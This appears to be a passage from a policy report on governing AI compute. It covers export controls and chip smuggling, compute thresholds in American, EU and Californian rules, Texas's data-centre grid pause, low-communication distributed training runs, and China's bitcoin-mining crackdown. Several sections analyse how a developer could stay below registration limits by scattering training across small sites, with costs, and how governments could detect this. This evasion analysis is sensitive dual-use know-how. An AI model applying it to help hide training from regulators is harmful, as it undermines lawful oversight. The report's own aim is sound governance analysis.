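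Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, has long argued that the controls help his Chinese competitors by sparing them competition from NVIDIA. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but events in 2026 partly support his argument. James found in August that Chinese chips were already taking over the market, and Beijing was confident enough to turn away better American ones. However, China had wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. Its government set self-sufficiency targets in 2015 and kept favouring domestic suppliers after the United States offered the H200. The controls brought Huawei customers sooner than it would otherwise have won them, and NVIDIA did not regain those customers when the controls were lifted.

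American export controls probably both limit the number of clusters China can build and help Chinese chipmakers by giving them a captive market. Which effect is larger depends on chipmaking equipment. The captive market gives these companies money and experience, but they cannot make millions of good chips without advanced lithography and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which the United States and its allies also restrict. Until China learns to make both, the controls will keep limiting its clusters. If it does learn, they will have created a competitor that no longer needs American suppliers. Russia is worse off than China because it has no comparable industry, and Yandex cannot readily replace even its old A100s.

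### Parcels and clusters

The controls are weakest against small quantities. A server with eight H100s fits in a crate. If smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in a year, they moved about 48 such servers a day across all routes, a tiny part of Asia's electronics trade. A few dozen chips are enough to run a stolen or published model, and no customs service can expect to stop every shipment of that size.

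Training a frontier model requires bringing the chips together again. A cluster of 140,000 H100s would draw almost 180 MW before cooling, which is hard to hide from satellites. But satellite images do not show whether the chips came from Huawei, a licensed sale or a smuggler. If the building is in China, the United States cannot send inspectors to find out, and by then the chips are beyond the reach of export controls.

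It has better chances in the countries through which the chips pass. In November Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The two figures can be checked against each other. A data centre that has imported 10,000 H100s should be able to draw about 13 MW for its servers. If it never uses more than 3 MW, most of the chips are idle or somewhere else, and the Malaysian government has the authority to inspect the site.

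## Reporting thresholds, permits and electricity as instruments of regulation

Governments besides Malaysia's have also begun to regulate AI computing within their own jurisdictions. In 2023 the United States began to require reports on very large training runs and clusters. The European Union regulates the resulting models. Texas stopped connecting new data centres to its grid, for reasons that had little to do with AI safety.

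### The American reporting duty of 2023

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act to require two kinds of report. Companies that were training or planning to train a very large model had to tell the government about the run, the protection of the weights and the results of safety tests. Anyone who acquired or owned a very large cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), set provisional compute thresholds until the Commerce Department defined its own:

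- for a model, more than 10²⁶ operations in training, or 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA;
- for a cluster, a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, in a single data centre with links faster than 100 gigabits per second.

A cluster at the threshold would need 10²⁶ / 10²⁰ = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 12 days, to reach the model threshold at full speed, and 29 days at a more realistic 40% utilisation. The 100,000 H100s in the earlier worked example would just meet the cluster threshold, and the run in that example was five times the model threshold. The largest site was that big in September 2024, almost a year after Biden signed the order, so the cluster duty was aimed mainly at machines that companies had yet to build.

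The order did not specify which number format to use when measuring a cluster's speed. At NVIDIA's advertised 16-bit speed, which assumes sparsity, 50,000 H100s would have been enough to reach the threshold. The order also counted only machines in a single data centre, which left out clusters divided among several smaller sites.

The two duties partly covered each other's gaps. The owner of 10,000 H100s did not have to report the cluster, but a company that trained a model on it for 290 days could pass the model threshold and then have to report the run. The owner of a large cluster had to report it before anyone trained a model on it, which gave the government an early warning.

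President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. Ansari thinks the order had already shown that governments can administer this kind of reporting. That is probably right, but it lasted less than fifteen months, and nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if a developer had a reason to lie.

Trump's order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, has no compute threshold. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order asks developers to let the government examine certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks determine whether the order covers it. These tests measure the danger more directly than a count of operations does, but they require a trained model, whereas a developer can estimate the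 number of operations before training begins. Participation is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline. However, the administration has also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

California has kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. According to Rahman, its law SB 53 requires developers of models above that threshold to be open about their safety practices and report incidents, and it forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. Penalties go up to $1 million. At $30,000 each, 100,000 H100s cost $3 billion, so the fine alone is unlikely to persuade a developer that can afford to train such a model to comply.

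The table shows how long it takes to reach each threshold at 40% utilisation. The last column is the largest site of May 2026.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Used in | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | 760,000 H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | Order 14110, for biological data (rescinded) | 7 hours | 42 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | 29 days | 2.9 days | 9 hours |
| 10²⁶ | Order 14110 (rescinded), California | 290 days | 29 days | 3.8 days |

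### Europe regulates the model

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A model can also fall into this category for other reasons, such as its effect on the European market. The company that offers such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

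These duties apply when a provider places a model on the EU market, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025) explains. The location of the chips does not matter. A developer that trains a model in Texas and sells it in France must comply, while a company that only rents out a cluster in France has no such duties. The Commission can therefore put pressure on an American developer, but it has no power over the developer's data centres in Texas and cannot stop a training run there.

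The EU AI Act's rules for new models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model to test it, and require the provider to fix problems. It can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*). The percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Losing its European customers could cost it more.

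The Commission sent its first formal requests for information that same month, probably on 24 August. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which must be too late, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. One set of requests, on safety and security, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

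It is unclear how binding these requests are. Mondaq calls them legally binding, but Mätzler says they were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's separate rules for AI systems (products built on models), a company may ignore a "simple" request but can be fined for a misleading answer. Requests to model providers fall under a different article, which requires each request to warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

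*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many had occurred and whether they had affected the EU. So far the Commission has publicly used only its power to ask questions.

Regulators also depend heavily on what companies tell them. Ansari notes that neither the EU nor the United States has built an independent way to verify the amount of computing that developers report. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament asked the EU to develop one. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on models, has limited staff for such work. Earlier in 2026, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

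Cloud companies could do part of the checking, because they already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. At 40% utilisation, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours, and one of 10²⁶ takes about 70 million. A cloud company can count those hours without looking at the customer's data. The method fails if the developer owns its cluster or divides its work among several cloud companies that do not compare records.

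### Texas pauses its grid connections

Texas has intervened more directly than Washington or Brussels. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott told the state's utility commission and ERCOT, which operates most of the Texan grid, to audit every data centre seeking a connection and to approve none until they finished. Companies had asked ERCOT for 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) puts the grid's record demand at 91 GW.

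Much of that queue is speculative. The head of the utility commission said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". In September ERCOT excluded 373 projects, with a combined demand of 302 GW, from its first joint study of large power users, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

Abbott's directive applied to data centres of any size, whether for AI, cloud storage or cryptocurrency. ERCOT responded the same day by postponing the joint study and pausing approvals to switch on data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. By the figures in the worked example, a 75 MW site can hold roughly 40,000 H100s, which could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten weeks. ERCOT's threshold, chosen for the sake of the grid, therefore covers smaller clusters than Biden's order did.

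Sites that generate all their own power and never connect to ERCOT were probably exempt from the pause, as were about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, according to The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), a legal note published the next day, advised developers in a hurry to consider starting up without ERCOT.

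But a private gas plant needs a permit for its emissions. On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres as well. In October two campaign groups noticed that it was still approving some construction permits, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The regulator then suspended those permits and shut down its automated filing system, so staff had to review applications on paper.

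Only the pause on environmental permits has ended. The regulator resumed normal reviews on 16 November, and the first permit seems to have gone to SpaceX for a $24 billion project, according to Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze*. The regulator said it had heard that ERCOT's audit was complete, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*, but ERCOT had only finished collecting information, with answers from 93% of 465 projects. As of 28 November, there was no public sign that ERCOT had resumed grid approvals. Its reports are due on 10 December, and the utility commission plans to discuss them a week later.

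By then Abbott had lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised an immediate moratorium on data centres until the legislature passed stricter rules. She takes office in January 2027.

Other places with strained grids have also restricted new data centres. Singapore stopped approving them in 2019 and resumed selectively in 2022. Ireland's grid operator largely stopped accepting new ones around Dublin in the early 2020s.

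### Leverage that nobody designed for AI

The questions in Abbott's audit covered financing, ownership, power, water and noise, but not what any data centre would compute. The answers would still give Texas much of what Biden's order had required cluster owners to report. Officials would learn who controls each site, where it is and how much electricity it is expected to use, and they could estimate the number of chips from the electricity figure.

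A grid operator can also make demands before a company has a working cluster, when being refused a connection would hurt the company most. To join ERCOT's joint study, most large projects had to put up $50,000 per megawatt as security, or $50 million for a 1 GW site. Under draft rules, a developer that withdrew would get back at most a fifth of that. A proposed standard contract would require large users to pay the full cost of their connection and accept audits of their water and energy use. It would also let ERCOT give their transmission capacity to someone else in some circumstances. *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* (Patel, 2026) reports that several operators publicly committed to Abbott's standards within a week of his directive.

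A state could use the same contract to make a developer report large training runs or admit safety inspectors. Texas has not tried this, and a court might question whether a utility commission has any authority over AI models. But the state would have a strong bargaining position, because a company that has ordered billions of dollars' worth of chips badly needs electricity to run them.

Texas can do less about a cluster once it is running. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, requires large electricity users to accept that the grid may cut them off in an emergency. A cutoff could stop a training run within seconds, unless the site has its own generators. However, the law was written for electricity shortages, and a governor who invoked it against a dangerous model would probably face a lawsuit. A government can go much further when its courts are unlikely to object, as Russia did with its decree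 reserving a tenth of private data-centre capacity.

Restricting electricity is also a crude way to regulate AI safety. A pause on grid connections delays harmless projects along with any dangerous ones. A limit set in megawatts loosens over time, because newer chips do more arithmetic with the same power.

### Why thresholds go out of date

A compute threshold can become too strict and too lenient at the same time. It becomes too strict because, as computing gets cheaper, a threshold that once covered only a few frontier models will eventually cover many ordinary ones. Ansari says the computing used for frontier training has doubled about every six months, a 64-fold increase in three years.

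A fixed computing threshold becomes too lenient because developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to figures collected by Rahman. DeepSeek reported using 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a sixth as much, for its V3 model of December 2024, which did better on most tests. The European threshold covers GPT-4 but not V3.

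Changing the threshold can correct only one of these errors at a time. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, which would spare smaller developers. But GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the higher threshold would have exempted it too. By the same estimate, GPT-5 also falls below California's threshold. The AI Act allows the Commission to update the EU threshold but has no formula for updating it automatically.

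Computing used after the initial training also makes thresholds harder to apply. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then spends another 3 × 10²⁴ teaching it to solve problems step by step. The total is above the EU's threshold, but neither stage is on its own, so the law has to specify which computing counts. Training thresholds also don't account for compressed models or for extra computation used to produce each answer.

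A compute threshold is still useful as an easy-to-apply first filter. Officials can use it to choose which training runs to examine before those runs begin, then correct its mistakes by testing the finished models. The EU's system comes fairly close to this, because its threshold creates only a presumption and the Commission can examine the models.

### Moving elsewhere

Developers can escape some rules more easily than others. A developer can avoid the Texan pause by moving a planned project to another state, to a Texan county outside ERCOT or to a site with its own power plant. It would have to build abroad to escape an American federal rule, and there it may need an export licence for the chips and, in the Gulf, would be within range of Iran's drones. Moving a cluster would not exempt it from the EU's rules, which it could escape only by giving up its European customers.

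Singapore's moratorium on new data centers led developers to build across the border in the Malaysian state of Johor, which is close enough to serve the same customers. A planned training cluster could go much farther away.

A finished cluster is harder to move than a planned one. Oracle told investors in September that it had taken delivery of six of the eight buildings at Stargate Abilene, in Texas. Epoch AI estimates that those six amount to 618 MW. Texas could impose new conditions on the site with little risk that Oracle would leave. But pauses usually apply to new projects, which can still go elsewhere.

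Governments also hesitate to use these powers because they want the investment. Even in the letter announcing the pause, Abbott wrote that Texas must keep creating jobs and leading in technology. Oracle's representatives promise 1,000 long-term jobs at Abilene and about $30 million a year for the city, although by another estimate the campus needs about 100 people to run it. The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026 to postpone the rules for many "high-risk" uses of AI. It left the duties for general-purpose models on schedule, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

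Voters may now be pushing American politicians to restrict data centres. In Texas both Democrats and Republicans fought local projects in 2026, mostly over water, pollution and the strain on the grid. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of concerns about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys cited by the *Financial Times* in a report that Uuk summarises. Politicians who owe their seats to these concerns have good reason to act on them, but a law that addressed complaints about water and electricity bills could do nothing to limit the training of dangerous models.

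## Training on scattered hardware, and China's ban on bitcoin mining

A training cluster stands in one place, so Texas can refuse it a grid connection and a drone can set it on fire. A developer that trained on many small machines in different places would have no single site to lose. But with ordinary training methods, machines connected over home internet lines would spend nearly all their time waiting for data. Newer methods exchange far less data and have made scattered training possible, although so far only for models well behind the frontier.

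### How low-communication training works

The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. A run repeats these steps:

1. Every group of chips starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each group trains its copy alone, on its own share of the text, for a fixed number of cycles.
3. Each group subtracts the weights it started with from the weights it has now. The result is its change.
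4. The groups send one another their changes and average them.
5. Each group adds the average to the weights it started with, so that all the copies are identical again.

Suppose one weight starts at 0.50, and two groups training alone move it to 0.56 and 0.52. Their changes are +0.06 and +0.02, the average is +0.04, and both groups continue from 0.54. (The original DiLoCo also carries over part of the average from earlier rounds.)

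DiLoCo's inventors had groups train alone for up to 500 cycles with only a small loss of performance, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). The loss grows with the number of groups, because the groups' copies of the model drift apart and the average of two good models can be worse than either. Going from one group to eight reduces performance as much as cutting the computing by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, a run with 10,000 groups would need six times the computing of an ordinary one.

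Developers also compress the changes. In the run described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers. Each number sent took 2 bits for a rounded value and 12 for its position, so each group of 4,096 took 896 bits instead of 131,072 at the usual 32 bits per number, a 146-fold reduction. Participants kept what they had not sent and added most of it to their next change.

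In DiLoCo, each group needs enough memory for a whole copy of the model, so a single gaming card can serve as a group only for small models. Each slice of the model can instead go on a different machine, but then the data that passes between slices also needs heavy compression.

### Company sites, small data centres and volunteers

A large company can spread a training run across many sites without any of this if it lays its own cables. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10 GW run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. A 4,800-kilometre fibre network would let the sites exchange results after every batch, as in ordinary training. Each batch would take about five seconds to compute and each exchange under a quarter of a second, so a 100-day run would take at most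 five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

Companies have already begun to split training across buildings and data centres. NVIDIA has tested training a model of 340 billion weights across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, and Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among buildings close together. OpenAI used several data centres for GPT-4.5, although the distances between them are not public, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025). The motive is electricity. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that 5 GW is hard to supply in one place and easier to find across several counties or states.

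Splitting a training run across several sites owned by one company does little to weaken state control. A 300 MW site is still visible from space, and the company must obey the courts of the country where it operates. The split gives more protection against attack, since losing one site removes only a small part of the computing. But if the sites exchange results after every batch, a cut cable or a fire at one site stops training at all of them until engineers remove that site from the run.

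Small data centres connected over the ordinary internet are a greater challenge to governments. Each might have a server or two of AI chips and draw no more power than a row of houses. Volunteers' machines are smaller still, and many use gaming graphics cards. Both arrangements need low-communication methods, and the results of training this way so far are the best evidence of how much they could reduce governments' leverage.

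### What developers have trained this way

For comparison, xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI considered the largest training run of 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Larger runs have probably followed, which would make the gap to the current frontier wider than the last column shows.

| Run | Completed | Weights (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | FLOP | Participants | Size relative to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
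| INTELLECT-1 | Late 2024 | 10 | 1 | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 sites with 112 H100s | 1/8,000 |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 | 1.2 | About 3 × 10²³ | Approved participants only | 1/1,700 |
| Covenant-72B | Early 2026 | 72 | 1.1 | 4.8 × 10²³ | 17 at a time on average, at least 70 in all | 1/1,000 |
| Pluralis-8B | June 2026 | 8.6 | 0.5 | 3.1 × 10²² | About 60 machines at a time, 330 in all | 1/16,000 |

The early models did poorly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects on which guessing scores 25%. Lidin and colleagues measured 32.7% for INTELLECT-1 and 24.2% for Consilience. Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, slightly above the 65.6% of Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in an ordinary data centre and released in 2023. Scattered training had caught up with a good public model from almost three years earlier, using about half as much training text.

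Anyone with at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips could join the Covenant-72B run. Eight B200s do as much arithmetic as about 18 H100s, so the participants were small professional data centres rather than hobbyists. A central validator tested whether each contribution improved the model and rejected those that looked copied or careless. Participants received rewards through a cryptocurrency network.

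Lidin and colleagues report that in each round the participants trained for 20 minutes and exchanged results for 70 seconds, with downloads limited to 500 megabits per second. These figures are inconsistent, because one participant's compressed change is about 2 GB, and downloading twenty of them at that speed would take more than ten minutes. The links were probably several times faster than stated, which makes the run weaker evidence that home internet connections are good enough.

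Volunteers have trained models together for years. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a run that volunteers finished in 22 days on consumer hardware, when a single server with eight V100 chips would have needed over three months. The latest and best-documented example is Pluralis-8B, which the company Pluralis Research organised from 14 May to 23 June 2026. In *Agora* (2026), Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues describe cutting the model into seven slices and assigning each new machine to the slice that most needed it. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run. Per unit of advertised chip speed, the run processed 63% as much text as an H100 cluster would have.

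The machines were less ordinary than "consumer hardware" suggests. Just over half had one of NVIDIA's two top gaming cards, but the median machine had 504 GB of working memory and a 703-megabit connection. Few gaming computers have even the 80 GB of memory that Pluralis required. Pluralis also supplied 44 machines of its own, including all those that handled the first and last slices.

The network worked about as fast as 22 H100s at the utilisation in the earlier worked example, which is less than three servers' worth. At that pace it would take about 36 years to reach the EU's threshold. Pluralis had more volunteers than places, admitting about 60 machines at a time and turning away two-thirds of applicants. But a network would need tens of thousands of times as many machines to approach the frontier, and nobody has shown that the method works at that size.

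### Whether scattered training will catch up

Epoch AI found that the largest scattered training runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends held, scattered training would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI does not expect this to happen by 2030, because the organisers would have to gather too many chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project ever, could have completed a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, similar in size to GPT-4's. Kryś and colleagues caution that this is only a rough guide, because the project simulated proteins, which is a different kind of work from training a model.

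Growth has been slower recently. Covenant-72B used eight times as much computing as INTELLECT-1 and followed it by about sixteen months, a growth rate of a little under fivefold a year. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but at that rate scattered training would not be catching up.

A change in how developers train models could help scattered training. After a model has learned from text, developers now spend much of their computing on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Scattered machines can easily generate these attempts, because each needs only a fairly recent copy of the model's weights. Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, used more than 800 machines this way for INTELLECT-2 in 2025. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, although the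 scattering may not have been the cause.

Extra computation on each answer can also make up for a small training run. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari suggests that it might cut the training needed for a capability from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10²⁴ FLOP. The owner would then need more chips to run the model, which would give the government back some of the control it lost over training.

### The cost of staying below every limit

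Rahman asks what a determined developer could do if a government restricted large training runs and required owners to register any site with more computing power than 16 H100s. That is the strictest limit he found in the literature, and a tiny fraction of the limit in Biden's order. A site at the limit would draw about 20 kilowatts, as much as 16 American homes use. Rahman assumes connections of 100 megabits per second and up to two years of training.

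His model multiplies the raw computing by several efficiency factors. Training alone between exchanges reduces its value by 2 to 10%, and compressing the changes reduces it by about 1%. Drift between copies usually causes a much larger loss, and can leave as little as 15% of the value. He also corrects for model size, because a small site cannot hold a large model and the developer therefore trains one that is too small on too much text. The last column gives the size of an ordinary, well-planned run that would produce an equally good model.

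| Target (FLOP) | Comparable to | Sites | Efficiency | Cost of hardware | Equivalent ordinary run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 60% | $6.3 million | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | EU threshold | 34 | 37% | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Llama 3.1 405B | 625 | 15% | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | California's threshold | 4,706 | 39% | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

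(The efficiency rises in the last row because the model switches to an arrangement in which sites share copies.)

Rahman's own figures do not support his conclusion that scattered training could match current frontier models. After the correction, the $3.8 billion network produces a model equivalent to GPT-4, which dates from 2023. He considers the correction too harsh because developers often overtrain small models to make them cheaper to run. That is true of modest overtraining, but the model in the last row gets 51 times the ideal amount of text for its size. This would take roughly 200 trillion tokens, more than ten times the number in FineWeb, a large public collection of web text. Rahman acknowledges that he assumes the developer has enough text.

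The costs also depend on the two-year limit on a training run. Rahman derives that limit by assuming that a treaty has slowed AI progress, so a long run is not obsolete before it ends. At today's rate of progress, the same reasoning would limit a run to four and a half months, so the developer would need more than five times the hardware. His efficiency factors come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, but he applies them to thousands of copies.

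The cheaper setups in the table are more worrying. A few million dollars' worth of chips at seven sites could in theory supply the computing to train DeepSeek-V3, which was better than GPT-4 on most tests. For now a developer has little reason to try, because training a model above the EU's threshold is legal and spreading the work across sites roughly triples the cost. That would change only if governments began to forbid large training runs.

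### How a government could find a scattered run

A scattered developer avoids having one conspicuous site but needs more chips, more premises and more people. Rahman recommends countermeasures that make use of this:

- **Registration by memory as well as speed.** Existing and proposed rules define a large cluster only by its speed. If owners also had to register any site with more specialised AI memory than 16 H100s have (1,280 GB), an evader would need about five times as many sites for an equally good model. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about 50% more.
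- **Chip tracking.** A register of who owns AI chips, combined with checks on where they are, would reveal large numbers that had gone missing. It would take years to cover most chips, because many of those already sold cannot support location checks.
- **Financial records.** A private company can hardly spend hundreds of millions of dollars on chips without leaving invoices and bank transfers for investigators to find.
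- **Whistleblowers.** Rewards for informants, like those proposed against chip smuggling, could work here because every site needs people to install and repair its machines.

He also recommends short-notice inspections, because evidence from one site can expose the rest. He advises against limiting internet speeds, because that would burden everyone, and he expects monitoring internet traffic to help little.

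Rahman rates chip tracking and whistleblowers as highly effective against private developers. Against a state that runs the network itself, he rates chip tracking as medium and whistleblowers as low. These are one researcher's judgements, but the difference is plausible, since a government can hide its purchases and imprison informants. The measures also largely fail to cover gaming cards, which nobody registers and which use a type of memory that the proposed limit does not count.

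Others are more pessimistic. Ansari, in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that if scattered training keeps scaling up, governments could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier training. He cites another researcher, Mueller, who argues that AI computing is just distributed computing, so a government could govern it only by controlling computers in general. Kryś and colleagues worry that a network without a central operator would have no "off-switch", because a government would have nobody to send an order to.

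The runs of 2026 still had such operators. Pluralis issued every machine a short-lived digital credential and could exclude any machine by not renewing it. The Covenant-72B participants exchanged their changes through a storage service run by Cloudflare, an American company. A court order to either company could have interrupted the run that relied on it. Such an order might not have ended Covenant-72B for good, because every participant had a full copy of the model and could have continued elsewhere. In the Pluralis run, each outside participant held only one slice of the model.

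Despite their worry, Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to stay relevant, because low-communication training changes where the chips can be but not how many a developer needs. They add that the largest companies can also adopt any improvement in scattered training. This is a good reason to expect frontier training to remain in large data centres, where governments can find it. Ansari's warning applies better to models a few years behind the frontier, which may still be dangerous enough to matter.

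### China's ban on bitcoin mining

No government has yet tried to stop scattered AI training, but China has tried to stop bitcoin mining, another kind of scattered computing. Miners run machines that compete to solve a numerical puzzle, and about every ten minutes the winner receives new bitcoins. Cheap coal power in Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia and hydropower in Sichuan and Yunnan had made China the centre of the industry. In May 2021 a committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, called for a crackdown on mining.

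The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, estimated each country's share of the world's bitcoin mining:

| | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| April 2021, before the crackdown | 46.0% | 16.8% | 8.2% |
| August 2021, just after it | 0% | 35.4% | 18.1% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 37.8% | 13.2% |

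China enforced the ban mainly through the electricity supply. A mine needs a large, steady supply, and the local power company knows where it goes. In June 2021 Sichuan gave its power companies two days to cut off 26 suspected mines. Yunnan ordered an inspection of miners' electricity use, and Inner Mongolia opened a hotline for reports from the public. The large mines closed within weeks. The bitcoin network's total computing speed, which anyone can estimate from how quickly miners solve the puzzles, fell by about half between May and early July.

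Many owners shipped their machines abroad, mostly to the United States and Kazakhstan, and the network had recovered by the end of the year. Kazakhstan ran short of electricity and cut off power to its miners in January 2022. The ban removed most mining from China but reduced the world's total for only a few months.

The zero for August is almost certainly wrong. Cambridge bases its estimates on the internet addresses of miners in a few cooperating pools, and some Chinese miners probably disguised their location. By September the estimate for China was back at 22%, and Cambridge concluded that substantial underground mining had developed, much of it in small, scattered operations or on power from outside the public grid. The machines in China made about 30 × 10¹⁸ guesses a second. Even if all of them had been among the most efficient of the time, they would have drawn about 900 MW, more than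 Epoch AI's estimate for Stargate Abilene in November 2026. According to Reuters, the mining-data company Hashrate Index still put China's share at about 14% in October 2025.

China's authoritarian government, which controls the country's power companies, closed the large mining sites almost at once but failed to eliminate the small ones in more than four years. This may be partly because officials didn't try hard enough, since some local officials had reason to tolerate miners who bought surplus electricity. A government that considered AI training a threat to its survival would probably search harder.

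### Why mining is easier to scatter than training

A mining machine needs almost no communication. Its task fits into 80 bytes, it makes trillions of guesses on its own, and it sends a short message when one succeeds. In the Covenant-72B training run, by contrast, each participant uploaded about 2 GB and downloaded up to 40 GB in every round of about twenty minutes. A mining machine can also lose its connection for a day without affecting the others, and adding one does not make the others less efficient, whereas each additional copy of a model in training adds to the drift between copies.

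Mining also needs less trust, because anyone can check a miner's answer instantly, whereas the organisers of Covenant-72B had to test contributions on samples of text to see whether they helped. A single mining machine earns money from its first day, while the participants in a training run have nothing to sell until enough of them have worked together for weeks or months. An underground training network would therefore need far more organisation than China's underground miners did, and investigators would have more people to question.

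Electricity inspection, however, would work much less well against training. Miners need a lot of power and compete on its price, so they cannot afford to pay much for it. Rahman's 34 sites for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would together draw about 0.7 MW. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, two years of electricity would cost about $1.2 million, compared with $31 million for the hardware. An inspector looking for unusual power bills could easily miss sites that each use only as much power as 16 homes. Chips are the scarcer input, so a government enforcing a ban on scattered training would have to track their sale and resale more closely than their power use. It would also need other governments to cooperate, or owners could move the chips abroad, as miners did with their machines.

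## Proposals for verified limits between states

A country that restricts large training runs only at home gives its rivals a chance to catch up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The two countries could accept the same limit, but neither would simply trust the other to comply. Each would want to know whether the other had declared all its clusters and how it was using the declared ones.

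### Finding the clusters

Epoch AI's public tracking, which combines satellite pictures with building permits and company records, shows what outsiders can find without a government's help. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) calculate in *How to Catch a GPU* that the sites Epoch AI had found held 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI's own estimate for March was 26%, perhaps because the two estimates used different versions of the data.

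Epoch AI has had more success tracing the chips' owners, and can link 15.7 million of them to a particular company. It attributes another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even after more work, about a million chips would remain unaccounted for, ten times as many as in the largest cluster of September 2024.

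Whether a satellite can pick out a site depends on the site's size. The last column of the table assumes 40% utilisation, as in the earlier worked example.

| H100s | Power for the servers | What shows from outside | Time to perform 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | Very large cooling plant | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a fairly small building | 3 days |
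| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.13 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 289 days |
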